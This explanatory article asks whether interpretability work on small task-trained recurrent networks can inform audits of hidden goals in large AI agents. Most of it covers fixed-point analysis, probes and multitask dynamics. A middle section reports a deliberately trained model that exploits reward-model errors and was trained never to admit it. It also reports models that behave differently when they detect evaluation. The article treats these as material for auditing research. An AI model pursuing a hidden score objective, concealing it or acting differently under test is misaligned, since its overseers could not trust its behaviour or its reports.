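# Whether interpretability of small task-trained recurrent networks can inform audits of goals in large AI agents

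## What are small task-trained recurrent networks, and what is an audit of an AI agent's goals?

A recurrent neural network updates an internal state at each time step, using its previous state and the current input. Neuroscientists train small ones, with tens or hundreds of units, on tasks taken from laboratory experiments with people and monkeys, then try to find out how the trained networks arrive at their answers. These networks are called *task-trained* because their weights come from training on a defined task rather than from fitting brain recordings.

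An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model, usually a large language model, has undesired objectives or hidden behaviours. One of the auditors' methods is to examine the model's internals. Neuroscientists do the same with their much smaller networks, which they can sometimes explain in detail. Whether their work is useful to auditors depends on what each group is looking for.

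### The recurrent update

A simple recurrent network fits in two lines:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

y(t) = V h(t) + c

Here h(t) is the hidden state, a list of each unit's activity at time t, and x(t) is the input at time t. W is a square table of recurrent weights, in which the entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j's activity at one step affects unit i at the next. U sets how strongly each input affects each unit, and b adds a constant input to each unit. The function f acts on each unit separately and makes the update nonlinear. A common choice is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The second line is the readout, in which V and c turn the hidden state into the output y(t). Training sets W, U, V, b and c, which then stay fixed while h changes as the network runs.

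Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the same equations with different symbols and point out that unrolling the network in time makes each step look like one layer of an ordinary layered network, except that every layer has the same weights. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural architectures, call a network static if it maps each input straight to an output and carries nothing over to the next evaluation. A recurrent network instead carries over its state h, so its output can depend on something that happened many steps earlier if h still holds a trace of it.

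### Seeing an angle, holding it, reporting it

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on a family of fifteen tasks. In one of them, MemoryPro, the network receives an angle, has to hold it through a delay, and then has to report it. There are 20 inputs. One is a fixation signal, which means "do not respond yet" while it is on. Four carry stimuli, as the sine and cosine of an angle in each of two channels, scaled by a strength A. The remaining fifteen are rule inputs, which tell the network which task to perform: the one for the current task is 1 and the others are 0. For an angle of 40 degrees, and leaving out the random noise on the inputs, a trial runs like this:

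| Period | Length (ms) | Fixation input | Stimulus input | Direction to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | 300–700 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Stimulus | 200–1,600 | 1 | A sin 40°, A cos 40° | none |
| Memory | 200–1,600 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Response | 300–700 | 0 | 0 | 40° |

The periods vary randomly in length so that the network cannot predict when one will end. Two of the three outputs give the sine and cosine of the reported direction. The third is a fixation output, with a target of 0.8 before the response and 0 during it. A response counts as correct if it falls within 18 degrees of the target direction and the fixation output has not dropped too early.

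The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is a weighted average of squared errors:

L = average over outputs i and times t of m(i,t) · (y(i,t) − y\*(i,t))²

where y\* is the target and m is a mask that sets how much each moment matters. Driscoll and colleagues set m to 0 for the first 100 milliseconds of the context and response periods, as a grace period, to 5 during the rest of the response, and to 1 elsewhere, with double weight on the fixation output. Training computes how L would change with a small change in each weight, tracing the effect backwards through the time steps, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. They repeated this, generally for about 50 million steps, until L stopped falling.

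When the response period begins, the input is the same whatever the angle was, so any difference between a report of 40 degrees and a report of 120 must come from the hidden state, h. The task appeals to investigators largely because they know in advance that h must contain the angle and only have to find out in what form. The example networks are also small, with 256 units, 20 inputs, 3 outputs, and a total of 71,683 weights and biases.

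Recent work of this kind is still small in scale. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) trains ten networks per task, each with 64 recurrent units and a different random starting point. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) uses a task closely related to MemoryPro, with trials of 512 time steps in which the output must stay at zero until the go signal. A low loss alone doesn't explain how even a network this small works. As Yang and Wang put it, successful training "does not mean knowing how the system works", and a neuroscientist's analysis starts with the trained network. A common approach is to look for fixed points, which are hidden states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant.

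### Training by target and training by reward

MemoryPro is a supervised task: the trainer supplies the right output for every moment of every trial. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, gave their networks a score instead. In their introductory task the network receives noisy evidence about whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. At each step it assigns probabilities to three actions (keep fixating, choose left, choose right) and the simulation draws one. A correct choice after the go signal earns +1, a wrong one 0, and a choice before the signal −1, which also ends the trial. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected return, the average over possible trials of the sum of rewards:

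J = E[ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(T+1)]

where ρ(t) is the reward at step t and T the last step at which the network can act. The method works by trial and error. After a batch of trials it makes an action more probable if more reward followed than a second network, the value network, had predicted, and less probable if less followed. The value network matters for learning, which is much less reliable without it, but the finished decision network performs the task on its own. The design is still in use: the networks in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which choose between goods on offer in varying quantities and probabilities, have one output for actions and another that predicts discounted future reward.

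For some tasks, it is hardly possible to specify a target. In one task on which Song and colleagues also trained networks, half the trials include a sure option with a small reward, which is worth taking only when the network is likely to be wrong about the dots. The best action then depends on the state of the evidence inside the network on that trial, so a trainer could not write down the right answer without first working out the full probabilistic solution.

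Reward training brings small networks closer to AI agents, since the network acts and its actions change what happens next. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a reward-trained network contains the objective J. J is a quantity in the training procedure. It appears nowhere in the update equation, and the finished network can run without receiving any reward. Whether anything inside the decision network stands for reward, or for the outcome that used to earn it, is a matter for measurement. (The word "goal" has several senses here, and not all of them apply to a network like this.)

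### Large agents and the trouble with good behaviour

A large AI agent is a large language model that acts over many steps, usually through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent among its examples and describes how developers build such systems. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it further on chosen examples. Next comes reinforcement learning, which in its two main forms rewards either answers that people prefer or answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics or coding. Finally, developers add scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan ahead and interact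 with the world.

Most of these models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of their input. They do not compress the whole past into one hidden state of fixed size, although Al Mubasher and Awad say that a running transformer can be described in recurrent terms.

Several training signals shape an agent's weights, one after another, and none of them directly specifies what the developer wants. A *learned objective* is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about, which may differ from the outcome that training was meant to reward. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish the two if both would lead to the same action in every situation tested.

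*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a chatbot that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately trained to seek high scores from a reward model. A reward model is a second AI system that imitates human ratings, and chatbots learn in part from its scores. A chatbot whose objective is a high score writes the same answers as one whose objective is to help people, except where the reward model is wrong. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught a model that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It went on to exploit the other five as well. Since nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the belief that they score well, the researchers concluded that the model's objective was the score. They also trained it never to admit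 this. A model with a deliberately planted property is called a *model organism*, and it lets auditors test their methods on a case where the answer is already known.

Two further facts make behaviour a weaker guide. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the Bengio report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites evidence that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots, so testing the chatbot does not establish how the agent will act. An alignment audit is an attempt to find out what produces a model's apparent good behaviour.

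### Probes and interventions

A *linear probe* is a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To probe for the angle in MemoryPro, one could record h during the delay on many trials, label each recording with that trial's angle, and find the weighted sums of unit activities that best predict the angle's sine and cosine. If these sums also predict well on new trials, the hidden state contains information about the angle that a weighted sum can extract.

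A probe can read a quantity from a network's hidden state even if the network doesn't use that quantity. Take a direction w in the space of hidden states for which W w = 0 and V w = 0. Under the update equation, adding any amount of w to h(t) leaves W h(t) and V h(t) unchanged, so neither the next state nor the output changes. The inputs could still write a quantity along w, where a probe could read it.

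A milder version of this happens in practice. Yang and Wang describe an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys saw moving coloured dots and a cue told them whether to judge the motion or the colour. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex still strongly represented the feature the monkeys were supposed to ignore, although it had little influence on their choices. A recurrent network trained on the task also represented the irrelevant feature but did not accumulate it over time as evidence. A probe for motion would presumably do well on the colour trials, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that motion was driving the choice.

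*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into the mechanisms inside neural networks, therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses. A *causal intervention* can then test a hypothesis by changing the activations or weights and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the angle task, one could take a trial with an angle of 40 degrees and shift the hidden state during the delay so that the probe reads 120. If the network then reports 120, that is good evidence that it was using what the probe found. If it still reports 40, the probe was reading something the network did not use for its report. Anthropic did something similar in its planted-objective model, switching internal features related to reward-model errors on and off, and found that these features caused the model to add the chocolate. However,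 the review also describes an unresolved dispute over whether one intervention technique, which swaps part of the activity between two runs, can make a mechanism appear where there is none.

Objectives are also harder to probe than angles because a probe can only find a concept that somebody has defined well enough to label. The experimenter chose the angle on every trial, so the labels were known, but nobody has a list of a deployed agent's true objectives. This is a large part of why auditors build model organisms. A model can also represent an objective without having it. Anthropic's model learned about the 52 errors before anyone trained it to exploit them, and a probe for that knowledge might well have succeeded even then.

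### The argument from small networks to large agents

The thought that work on small recurrent networks could inform audits rests on three premises:

1. Researchers can understand small task-trained recurrent networks.
2. Something from that work carries over to large AI agents.
3. What carries over bears on the agents' objectives.

All of these claims have to hold. The strength of the claim about understanding depends on what counts as understanding. By the practical standard that Sharkey and colleagues set, knowing the mechanism should let a person predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical end with the network. A persuasive picture of the hidden states is not enough to meet that standard. The claim about objectives is easy to overlook, because an explanation can be correct and carry over to a large model without revealing the model's objectives.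 For example, an auditor might learn exactly how an agent keeps a file name in memory over a long job without learning what the agent is trying to bring about.

"Something", in the premise about carrying over, could mean findings, methods or standards of evidence, and the case for each is different.

A finding is a claim about how networks work. For example, Driscoll and colleagues found that their networks store a remembered angle on a ring of fixed points, and that a network trained to report either the angle or its opposite uses the same ring for both tasks. This finding would carry over to a large language model only if the model contained something similar, despite its different architecture and very different training history.

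Methods can transfer between networks that are less alike than findings require. A probe or an intervention may work well on a transformer that contains no rings. But a method can depend on features of the small network that the large one lacks, such as an input that stays constant long enough for a search for fixed points to make sense.

Standards of evidence are rules about what a researcher must show before others should believe an explanation. For example, the researcher might have to show that the explanation predicted the result of an intervention, that it holds in networks trained from other random starting points, or that the method gives the right answer on a network whose workings are already known. These standards could carry over to audits even if no findings or particular techniques did. However, it would be hard to credit research on small recurrent networks for them, since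 auditors might have arrived at the same standards without it.

Sharkey and colleagues give arguments both for and against the premise that findings from small networks carry over to large ones. Biologists study a few species in depth, such as fruit flies and mice, then apply the insights and tools to other species, and interpretability researchers could do the same with a few well-chosen networks. But they also warn that a focus on small toy models may reward methods that fail in the realistic settings where safety is at stake. Their example of a toy model is a small transformer that does modular addition. The large models it is meant to shed light on are also transformers, so a 256-unit recurrent network that reports angles resembles them even less.

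## How do researchers work out what a small recurrent network computes?

The premise that researchers can understand small recurrent networks rests largely on fixed-point analysis. Sussillo and Barak (2012) showed in *Opening the Black Box* how to use it on trained networks, whose workings nobody had designed.

The hidden state of a 1,000-unit network is a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and every update moves the point. The rule for moving it is nonlinear, so the motion can differ from one region to the next. But near a place where the motion stops, the rule is approximately linear, and linear systems are easy to analyse. Researchers therefore find the places where the point stops or nearly stops, describe the motion around each, and try to work out from this how the network does its task.

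### The steps

We can write the update from the previous section as h(t+1) = F(h(t), x), where F stands for the whole calculation f(W h + U x + b).

1. Hold the input x constant. A state that stays put under one input will usually move under another, so a fixed point is always a fixed point for a particular input.
2. Search for states that minimise q(h) = ½|F(h, x) − h|². The difference F(h, x) − h is the movement in one step, so q is half the squared speed, and it equals zero only at a fixed point. A search can end in different places depending on where it starts, so researchers start many searches, usually from states that the network passes through during the task.
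3. Linearise around each fixed point h\*. If the state is a small displacement δ away from h\*, then one step later the displacement is approximately J δ. J is the Jacobian, a table in which the entry in row i and column j gives the change in unit i's next value per small change in unit j's present value.
4. Find the eigenvalues of J. An eigenvector is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor. Displacements die away if |λ| is below 1, grow if it is above 1, and persist if it is close to 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and indicate rotation. A fixed point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in size, and a *saddle* if some are above and some below.
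5. Intervene. Push the state, or change the input, and check that the network does what the account predicts.

Running the network until it settles finds attractors, and running its equations backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither method finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak's search finds all three kinds, as well as *slow points*, where q is small but not zero.

### A one-unit memory

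A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input has the update h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)). The continuous-time version, which is easier to follow by hand, is

dh/dt = −h + tanh(2h)

Both have the same fixed points, since the unit's value h doesn't change when h = tanh(2h). One solution is 0. Another is about 0.96, because tanh(1.92) is about 0.96. By symmetry, about −0.96 is also a solution.

In continuous time, a fixed point is stable if the slope of the right-hand side is negative and unstable if it is positive. The slope here is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2h)), which is +1 at h = 0 and about −0.83 at h = ±0.96, where tanh²(2h) is about 0.917.

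| Fixed point | Slope | What happens to a small displacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.96 | −0.83 | Halves about every 0.8 time units |
| 0 | +1 | Doubles about every 0.7 time units |
| +0.96 | −0.83 | Halves about every 0.8 time units |

The unit therefore stores one bit. If h starts above 0, it ends at +0.96, and if it starts below 0, it ends at −0.96.

An input u added inside the tanh can flip the bit, so that dh/dt = −h + tanh(2h + u). If the unit is at −0.96 and u jumps from 0 to 1, the right-hand side becomes 0.96 + tanh(−0.92), or about +0.23, and h begins to rise. It crosses 0 after about 2.2 time units if u stays at 1. If the pulse lasts 3 units, h reaches about 0.5 by the time it ends and then continues to +0.96. If the pulse lasts only 1 unit, h reaches only about −0.7 and then falls back to −0.96.

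A pulse that is too weak doesn't change the bit, however long it lasts. With u = 0.5, the lower attractor moves to about −0.80 but doesn't disappear, and h settles there until the pulse ends. The lower attractor disappears only when u exceeds about 0.53. Researchers therefore need the fixed points found with the input on to explain how the unit changes its bit, in addition to those found with the input off, which explain how it keeps it.

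### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network to hold three bits at once. Each of its three inputs was usually zero but occasionally pulsed to +1 or −1. Each output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network had to be able to store any of eight combinations of signs.

Searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between the attractors much as 0 lies between −0.96 and +0.96. The last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. A person designing this memory would probably have left them out, along with the surplus saddles between some pairs of attractors.

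To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and gradually increased the pulse size from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until one was large enough to carry it over to the new memory. This is good evidence that the network used a saddle for that transition. For the other 23 single-bit transitions, the evidence is the layout of the fixed points.

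### Choosing between motion and colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) had monkeys judge either the motion or the colour of moving dots. The researchers wanted to know how the same motion signal could decide a monkey's choice when it was judging motion and have almost no effect when it was judging colour.

Since the irrelevant signal was still strong in the prefrontal cortex, filtering on the way there was not a good explanation. Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 sites that picked up several neurons at once, in two monkeys, and found that strong motion to be ignored could even produce a larger response than moderate motion to be judged. (For colour, the evidence from one of the monkeys was ambiguous.)

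They then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received two noisy inputs, one for motion and one for colour, and two context signals, one of which was on. By the end of each trial, its single output had to be +1 or −1, depending on which way the relevant evidence pointed. The training did not specify how the network should ignore the irrelevant input.

With the motion and colour inputs off and a context signal on, the fixed points lay in a row. At each point, one eigenvalue was close to zero, which in continuous time means neither growth nor decay, and the others were strongly negative. The network's state could therefore rest anywhere along the row and would return to it if pushed off sideways, an arrangement called a *line attractor*. The state's position along the line represented the running total of the evidence, and a stable attractor at each end represented one of the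 two choices. Each context had its own line, which existed only while that context signal was on.

To see how the network selected its evidence, Mante and colleagues started it on the line and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse moved the state along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. The state then settled back onto the line, which carried it further in the same direction in the motion context but undid the movement in the colour context. For colour pulses, the effects of the two contexts were reversed.

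A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let a be the position along the line and b the distance from it. A motion pulse moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and a colour pulse moves it to (1, −1), so each moves it by 1 along the line. Suppose that in the motion context the state then follows

da/dt = b, db/dt = −b

As the distance b decays to zero, a gains what b loses. It therefore ends at 1 + 1 = 2 after a motion pulse and at 1 − 1 = 0 after a colour pulse, which has no lasting effect. If the colour context changes the first equation to da/dt = −b, the two results swap.

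In the motion context, a + b stays constant while the network settles, so a pulse has a lasting effect only if it changes a + b. The *selection vector* is (1, 1), the direction along which this sum increases. In the colour context, it is (1, −1). In general, the line runs along the Jacobian's right eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, and the selection vector is the corresponding left eigenvector. In the trained network, the selection vector turned with the context and stayed at right angles to the irrelevant input.

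A researcher who measured only how far each pulse pushed the state towards a choice would have concluded that both inputs affected the choice in both contexts. They would have needed the Jacobian to see that the network would soon cancel the effect of one of them.

It is less certain how far the mechanism applies to the monkeys. In the network, the motion and colour signals lasted as long as the dots did, whereas in the monkeys they faded before the dots disappeared. The line attractor also depended on the training conditions. When Mante and colleagues trained a network only on strong evidence and without internal noise, it developed a saddle point instead of a line attractor, because the task did not require adding up evidence over a long period. The selection vector worked in the same way in both networks.

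### Counting words in reviews

Laboratory tasks are simple by design, and networks trained on them may develop simple mechanisms only for that reason. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried the method on ordinary text in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Their networks read a review one word at a time and then judged whether it was positive or negative. The researchers trained four kinds of recurrent network on each of three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The four included the LSTM and the GRU, which have learned gates that control what the network keeps.

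Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a nearly one-dimensional curve aligned with the readout. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The network was adding up evidence on an approximate line attractor, as Mante's network had done.

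The eigenvalues determine how long a word's effect lasts in the network's state. A displacement that shrinks by a factor λ at each word falls to about 37% of its original size after |1/ln|λ|| words, which is its time constant. The time constant was around 1,000 words for the slowest direction and around 100 for the next two. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, the slowest direction would keep about 84% of the opening word's effect, and a direction with a time constant of 100 words would keep about 17%.

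Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement across the architectures and datasets, except in a plain recurrent network, which used a different solution. They concluded that, in nearly all cases, the networks mainly count positive and negative words.

If so, the networks should do about as well as a "bag of words" classifier, which ignores word order altogether. The accuracies on test reviews mostly bear this out:

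| Classifier | Yelp (%) | IMDB (%) | Stanford Sentiment (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 93.4 | 88.5 | 79.7 |
| Plain recurrent | 93.0 | 87.1 | 78.1 |
| Update gate | 95.7 | 88.0 | 77.7 |
| GRU | 95.8 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
| LSTM | 95.1 | 86.9 | 80.1 |

On Yelp, the three gated networks beat the bag of words by about two percentage points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that these networks had a further mechanism, which they had not identified, for phrases such as "not bad". On IMDB, all four networks did slightly worse than the bag of words, so the accuracies there are no evidence of anything beyond counting.

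The account also falls short as a replacement for the network. When the researchers predicted each next state from the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point, the error was around 10%. These errors accumulated over many steps until the predicted path diverged from the real one, and the linearised version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM did. The account provides only partial understanding by Sharkey and colleagues' standard, which requires predicting behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. It correctly describes in outline how the network treats most reviews, but doesn't explain how the network handles a sentence whose meaning depends on "not".

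### When the method is justified

The linear approximation is good where the term J δ is larger than the effects it leaves out, which are any remaining drift at the point itself and the curvature of F. Sussillo and Barak checked the curvature in a 200-unit network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. The linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term at every frequency, and the eigenvalues gave the frequencies accurately, even though the network's state circled far from its fixed points.

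Sussillo and Barak kept the constant input on during the search in that network, because it specified the frequency and the fixed points did not exist without it. In the three-bit memory they set the input to zero, because the pulses were brief and they wanted to know what the network did between them. In MemoryPro, the remembered-angle task, the inputs change from one period to the next but stay constant within each (apart from noise), and each period has its own fixed points. Text is the hardest case, because the input changes at every word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could use zero as their constant input because it was very close to the average of the word vectors, and they treated each word as a push away from it.

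Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to report the average of the last two pulses, which requires it to hold two numbers. They found a sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. Drift along the sheet was visible in simulations lasting 1,000 seconds, but an ordinary trial took about 30 seconds, so the points were effectively fixed for the task.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between growth and decay. An ideal line attractor has an eigenvalue on that border at every point, which allows it to hold a running total. The theorem therefore does not cover the mechanism found in both of these case studies. According to *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith,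 Linderman and Sussillo, 2021), this limitation does not seem to have caused much trouble in practice. Even so, the evidence for a line attractor has to come from tests on the network in question.

### Later methods

The standard search lists fixed points but doesn't show which one to use for a given state, and errors build up when researchers run the linear approximation forward. To address both problems, Smith and colleagues trained the recurrent network alongside a second model that follows different linear rules in different regions of state space. For each state, a small additional network proposes the point around which to linearise. The training loss penalises both proposals that are not fixed points and differences between the two models' states.

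On a three-bit memory task and a version of Mante's task, the switching model made much less error over whole trials than the standard approximation made over a single step. But on the three-bit task, joint training also changed the network's solution, which the method was meant to explain. Ordinary training had produced stable attractors with saddles between them, as in Sussillo and Barak's network, whereas joint training produced eight points that were only marginally stable, even when it started from the weights of a network that already had the ordinary solution. The solution to Mante's task hardly changed.

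This may help someone designing a new network, since the result is easier to analyse. But it is a serious drawback for someone who needs to know how an existing network works, because an accurate account of the retrained network could be false of the original. An auditor who fine-tuned a language model to make it more interpretable would have the same problem.

*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a researcher has recordings of a network's activity but not its weights, as with a brain. The model generates a set of recurrent weights for each trial and adjusts them until a network with those weights reproduces the recorded activity. The researcher can then look for fixed points in the inferred network.

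Many sets of weights can produce the same activity, so a good fit does not show that the inferred mechanism is right. Jamkhandi and colleagues therefore tested JEDI on a network trained on MemoryPro, whose fixed points Driscoll and colleagues had already described. They used 2,880 trials and treated each period of the task as a separate system. JEDI reproduced the activity well (an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and recovered fixed points arranged much like the originals, including an approximate ring for the remembered angle.

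Another of their tests shows why known answers matter. They drove a network with sine waves of increasing frequency and checked whether the eigenvalues of the inferred weights matched those frequencies. The standard version of JEDI, which restricts the recurrent weights to a few dominant patterns, passed. A version without that restriction failed, although it had accurately reproduced a similar network's activity in an earlier experiment. The restriction is also a weakness, because the researcher has to choose the number of patterns in advance and, with a brain, has no known answer to check that choice against.

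An AI developer has the weights of its own models, so it doesn't need to infer them. An auditor could still use the test from JEDI, which resembles the use of model organisms, and the warning that a close match to the activity does not replace that test.

### How an answer arises, and what it is for

Fixed-point analysis explains how a network turns its inputs into an output. It can show where the network stores a number, which inputs change that number, and how a context signal determines which evidence affects the output. It does not show what outcome, if any, the network's behaviour is directed towards.

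Fixed-point analysis uses only the finished weights and the inputs. If two training procedures, one rewarding correct choices and the other supplying target outputs, produced identical weights, the two networks would have identical fixed points. An objective may still be detectable in principle, since whatever objective a network has must depend on its weights. But a researcher would have to look for something that fixed points do not describe by themselves, such as a representation of an outcome that the network uses to choose between actions.

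A learned objective concerns an outcome that the system's behaviour can affect, so a network does not have a goal merely because its state returns to an attractor after a disturbance. The one-unit memory returns to +0.96, a value of its own activity, whatever is happening outside it. The sentiment network's verdict does not change the next word of the review, and the output of Mante's network does not move the dots. Neither network had an outcome to influence, so even a complete account of its dynamics could not have shown how a network pursues one.

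## How does one network store and switch between many tasks?

The networks in the previous section each performed a single task, or at most selected between two kinds of evidence. Researchers have also trained single networks on fifteen, twenty or fifty tasks, so that all the tasks share one set of recurrent weights. In most of these experiments, rule inputs specify the task.

A rule input can act in only one way. If the rule input for task k is 1 and the others are 0, the update from the first section becomes

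h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + S s(t) + r(k) + b)

Here s(t) holds the stimulus and fixation inputs, S holds their weights, and r(k) is the column of input weights for rule k. This column has one number per unit and stays constant throughout the trial. W, S and b are the same for every task, so in a 256-unit network the only built-in difference between two tasks is the 256 numbers added to the units' inputs.

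A constant input can still make a large difference, as in the one-unit memory. With u = 0.5, its attractors are at about −0.80 and 0.99, with an unstable point between them at about −0.58. With u = −0.5, the signs of all three points flip, so the unstable point is at about +0.58. A unit that starts at 0 therefore rises to 0.99 when u = 0.5 and falls to −0.99 when u = −0.5, although its recurrent weight is 2 in both cases.

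### Clusters of units

A group at New York University trained 256-unit networks on twenty tasks at once, most of them standard in animal experiments. In Go, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in Anti it responds in the opposite direction. The delayed versions of both add a memory period. In other tasks, the network picks the stronger of two stimuli or reports whether two stimuli match.

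To find which units took part in which tasks, the group calculated each unit's *task variance*, which is how much its activity varies across stimuli within a task. Units with similar profiles across tasks formed about 15 clusters. Silencing one cluster mainly impaired performance on the Anti tasks, while silencing either of two others impaired decisions that relied on one particular stimulus channel.

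For a pair of tasks A and B, a unit's two variances give a single score:

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A unit with variances of 0.09 and 0.01 scores 0.8, so it works mostly on A. The group applied this score to a pair of tasks much like Mante's motion and colour judgements. The scores formed three peaks, with one set of units working mainly in the first context, another mainly in the second, and a third equally in both. When the group silenced the first set, the network could no longer do the first task but did the others normally. Silencing the units common to both contexts damaged performance on every decision task. The network switched tasks through its connections, with the rule input for the second context inhibiting the units that served the first.

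However, clusters like these depend on the network's design and training. Among 256 networks with different settings, most networks whose units had no upper limit on their activity developed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh or a similar activation function had only two, the fewest that the clustering method allowed. Driscoll and colleagues later found that tanh networks group their tasks in much the same way, but along combinations of units instead of single units. A researcher who silenced units one cluster at a time would probably miss this grouping.

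The order of training also affects how a network shares units between tasks. When the New York group taught tasks one after another, using a technique that protects the weights that earlier tasks depend on, most units worked in both contexts. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one of Mante's monkeys resembled these networks more than the clustered ones.

### Adding and subtracting rules

If tasks share parts, it might be possible to specify one task by combining the rules for others. Take the rule inputs for Go, Delayed Go, Anti and Delayed Anti, in that order. The New York group gave trained networks this combination:

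Anti + (Delayed Go − Go) = (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 1, 0)

The networks performed Delayed Anti well, even though the rule input for that task stayed at 0. They failed with other combinations of rule inputs, such as Anti + Delayed Go without the subtraction.

The arithmetic works if each rule's column of weights is a sum of parts. Suppose r(Go) = g, r(Delayed Go) = g + d, r(Anti) = a and r(Delayed Anti) = a + d, where d is the part that turns a task into its delayed version. Then a + (g + d) − g = a + d, which is the column for Delayed Anti. The trained networks' weights had roughly this structure. So did their hidden states, in which the step from Go to Delayed Go pointed in nearly the same direction as the step from Anti to Delayed Anti.

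These networks had already been trained on Delayed Anti under its own rule, so the result shows that combining rules can make a network perform a task it has learned, but not that it could perform a new one. The arithmetic also failed for the matching tasks, in which the network responds if two stimuli are the same, belong to the same category, or differ, depending on the task. Combining the rules for three of these tasks did not make the network perform the fourth.

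### What the rule input moves

The New York group had shown which units took part in each task, but not what those units did. Driscoll and colleagues used fixed points to find out, starting with a network trained only on MemoryPro, the remembered-angle task.

Before the stimulus appears, this network's state rests at a fixed point in the middle of a ring of other fixed points. The stimulus pushes the state outwards, in a direction that depends on the angle. When the stimulus disappears, the inputs return to what they were at the start, so the fixed points do too. But the state is now near the ring and settles there instead of returning to the middle. Until then, the ring lies in directions that don't affect the output. When the fixation input goes off, the ring rotates into directions that do, and the network outputs the angle.

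Fixed points found under different inputs might be the same structure in a new position, or they might be unrelated. To distinguish these cases, Driscoll and colleagues changed one input into the other in small steps:

u(α) = (1 − α) u(A) + α u(B)

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the fixed points at each step. In MemoryPro, a ring was present at every step from the memory input to the response input, which is good evidence that the network uses a single ring for both memory and response. If a fixed point had jumped or changed its stability, that would have suggested two separate structures but would not have proved there were two, since another path between the same two inputs might have been smooth.

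They then trained a network on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, in which the correct response is opposite to the stimulus, and gradually changed one rule into the other. During the stimulus, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The rule input moved the unstable point, so the same stimulus sent the state to one side in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti, much as u did in the one-unit example. After the stimulus, both tasks used the same ring, and the state's position on it depended on the direction of the response. A stimulus at 40 degrees in MemoryAnti would therefore put the state in about the same place as a stimulus at 220 degrees in MemoryPro.

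Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable pattern of this kind a *dynamical motif*. Their networks trained on all fifteen tasks contained several:

| Motif | What it does | Examples of tasks that share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring attractor | Holds an angle | MemoryPro, MemoryAnti |
| Plane attractor | Holds a stimulus's strength as well | Two tasks that compare the strengths of successive stimuli |
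| Pair of point attractors | Holds a category | Two categorisation tasks |
| Decision boundary, with an unstable fixed point | Pushes the state towards one category or the other | The same two categorisation tasks |
| Rotation of the ring | Turns a stored angle into a response | MemoryPro, MemoryAnti |

In the categorisation tasks, the motif closely fits what the task requires. The network has to respond if two successive angles fall on the same side of 180 degrees or, in the other version, on opposite sides. It only needs to remember which side the first angle was on, not the angle itself, and two point attractors store that side.

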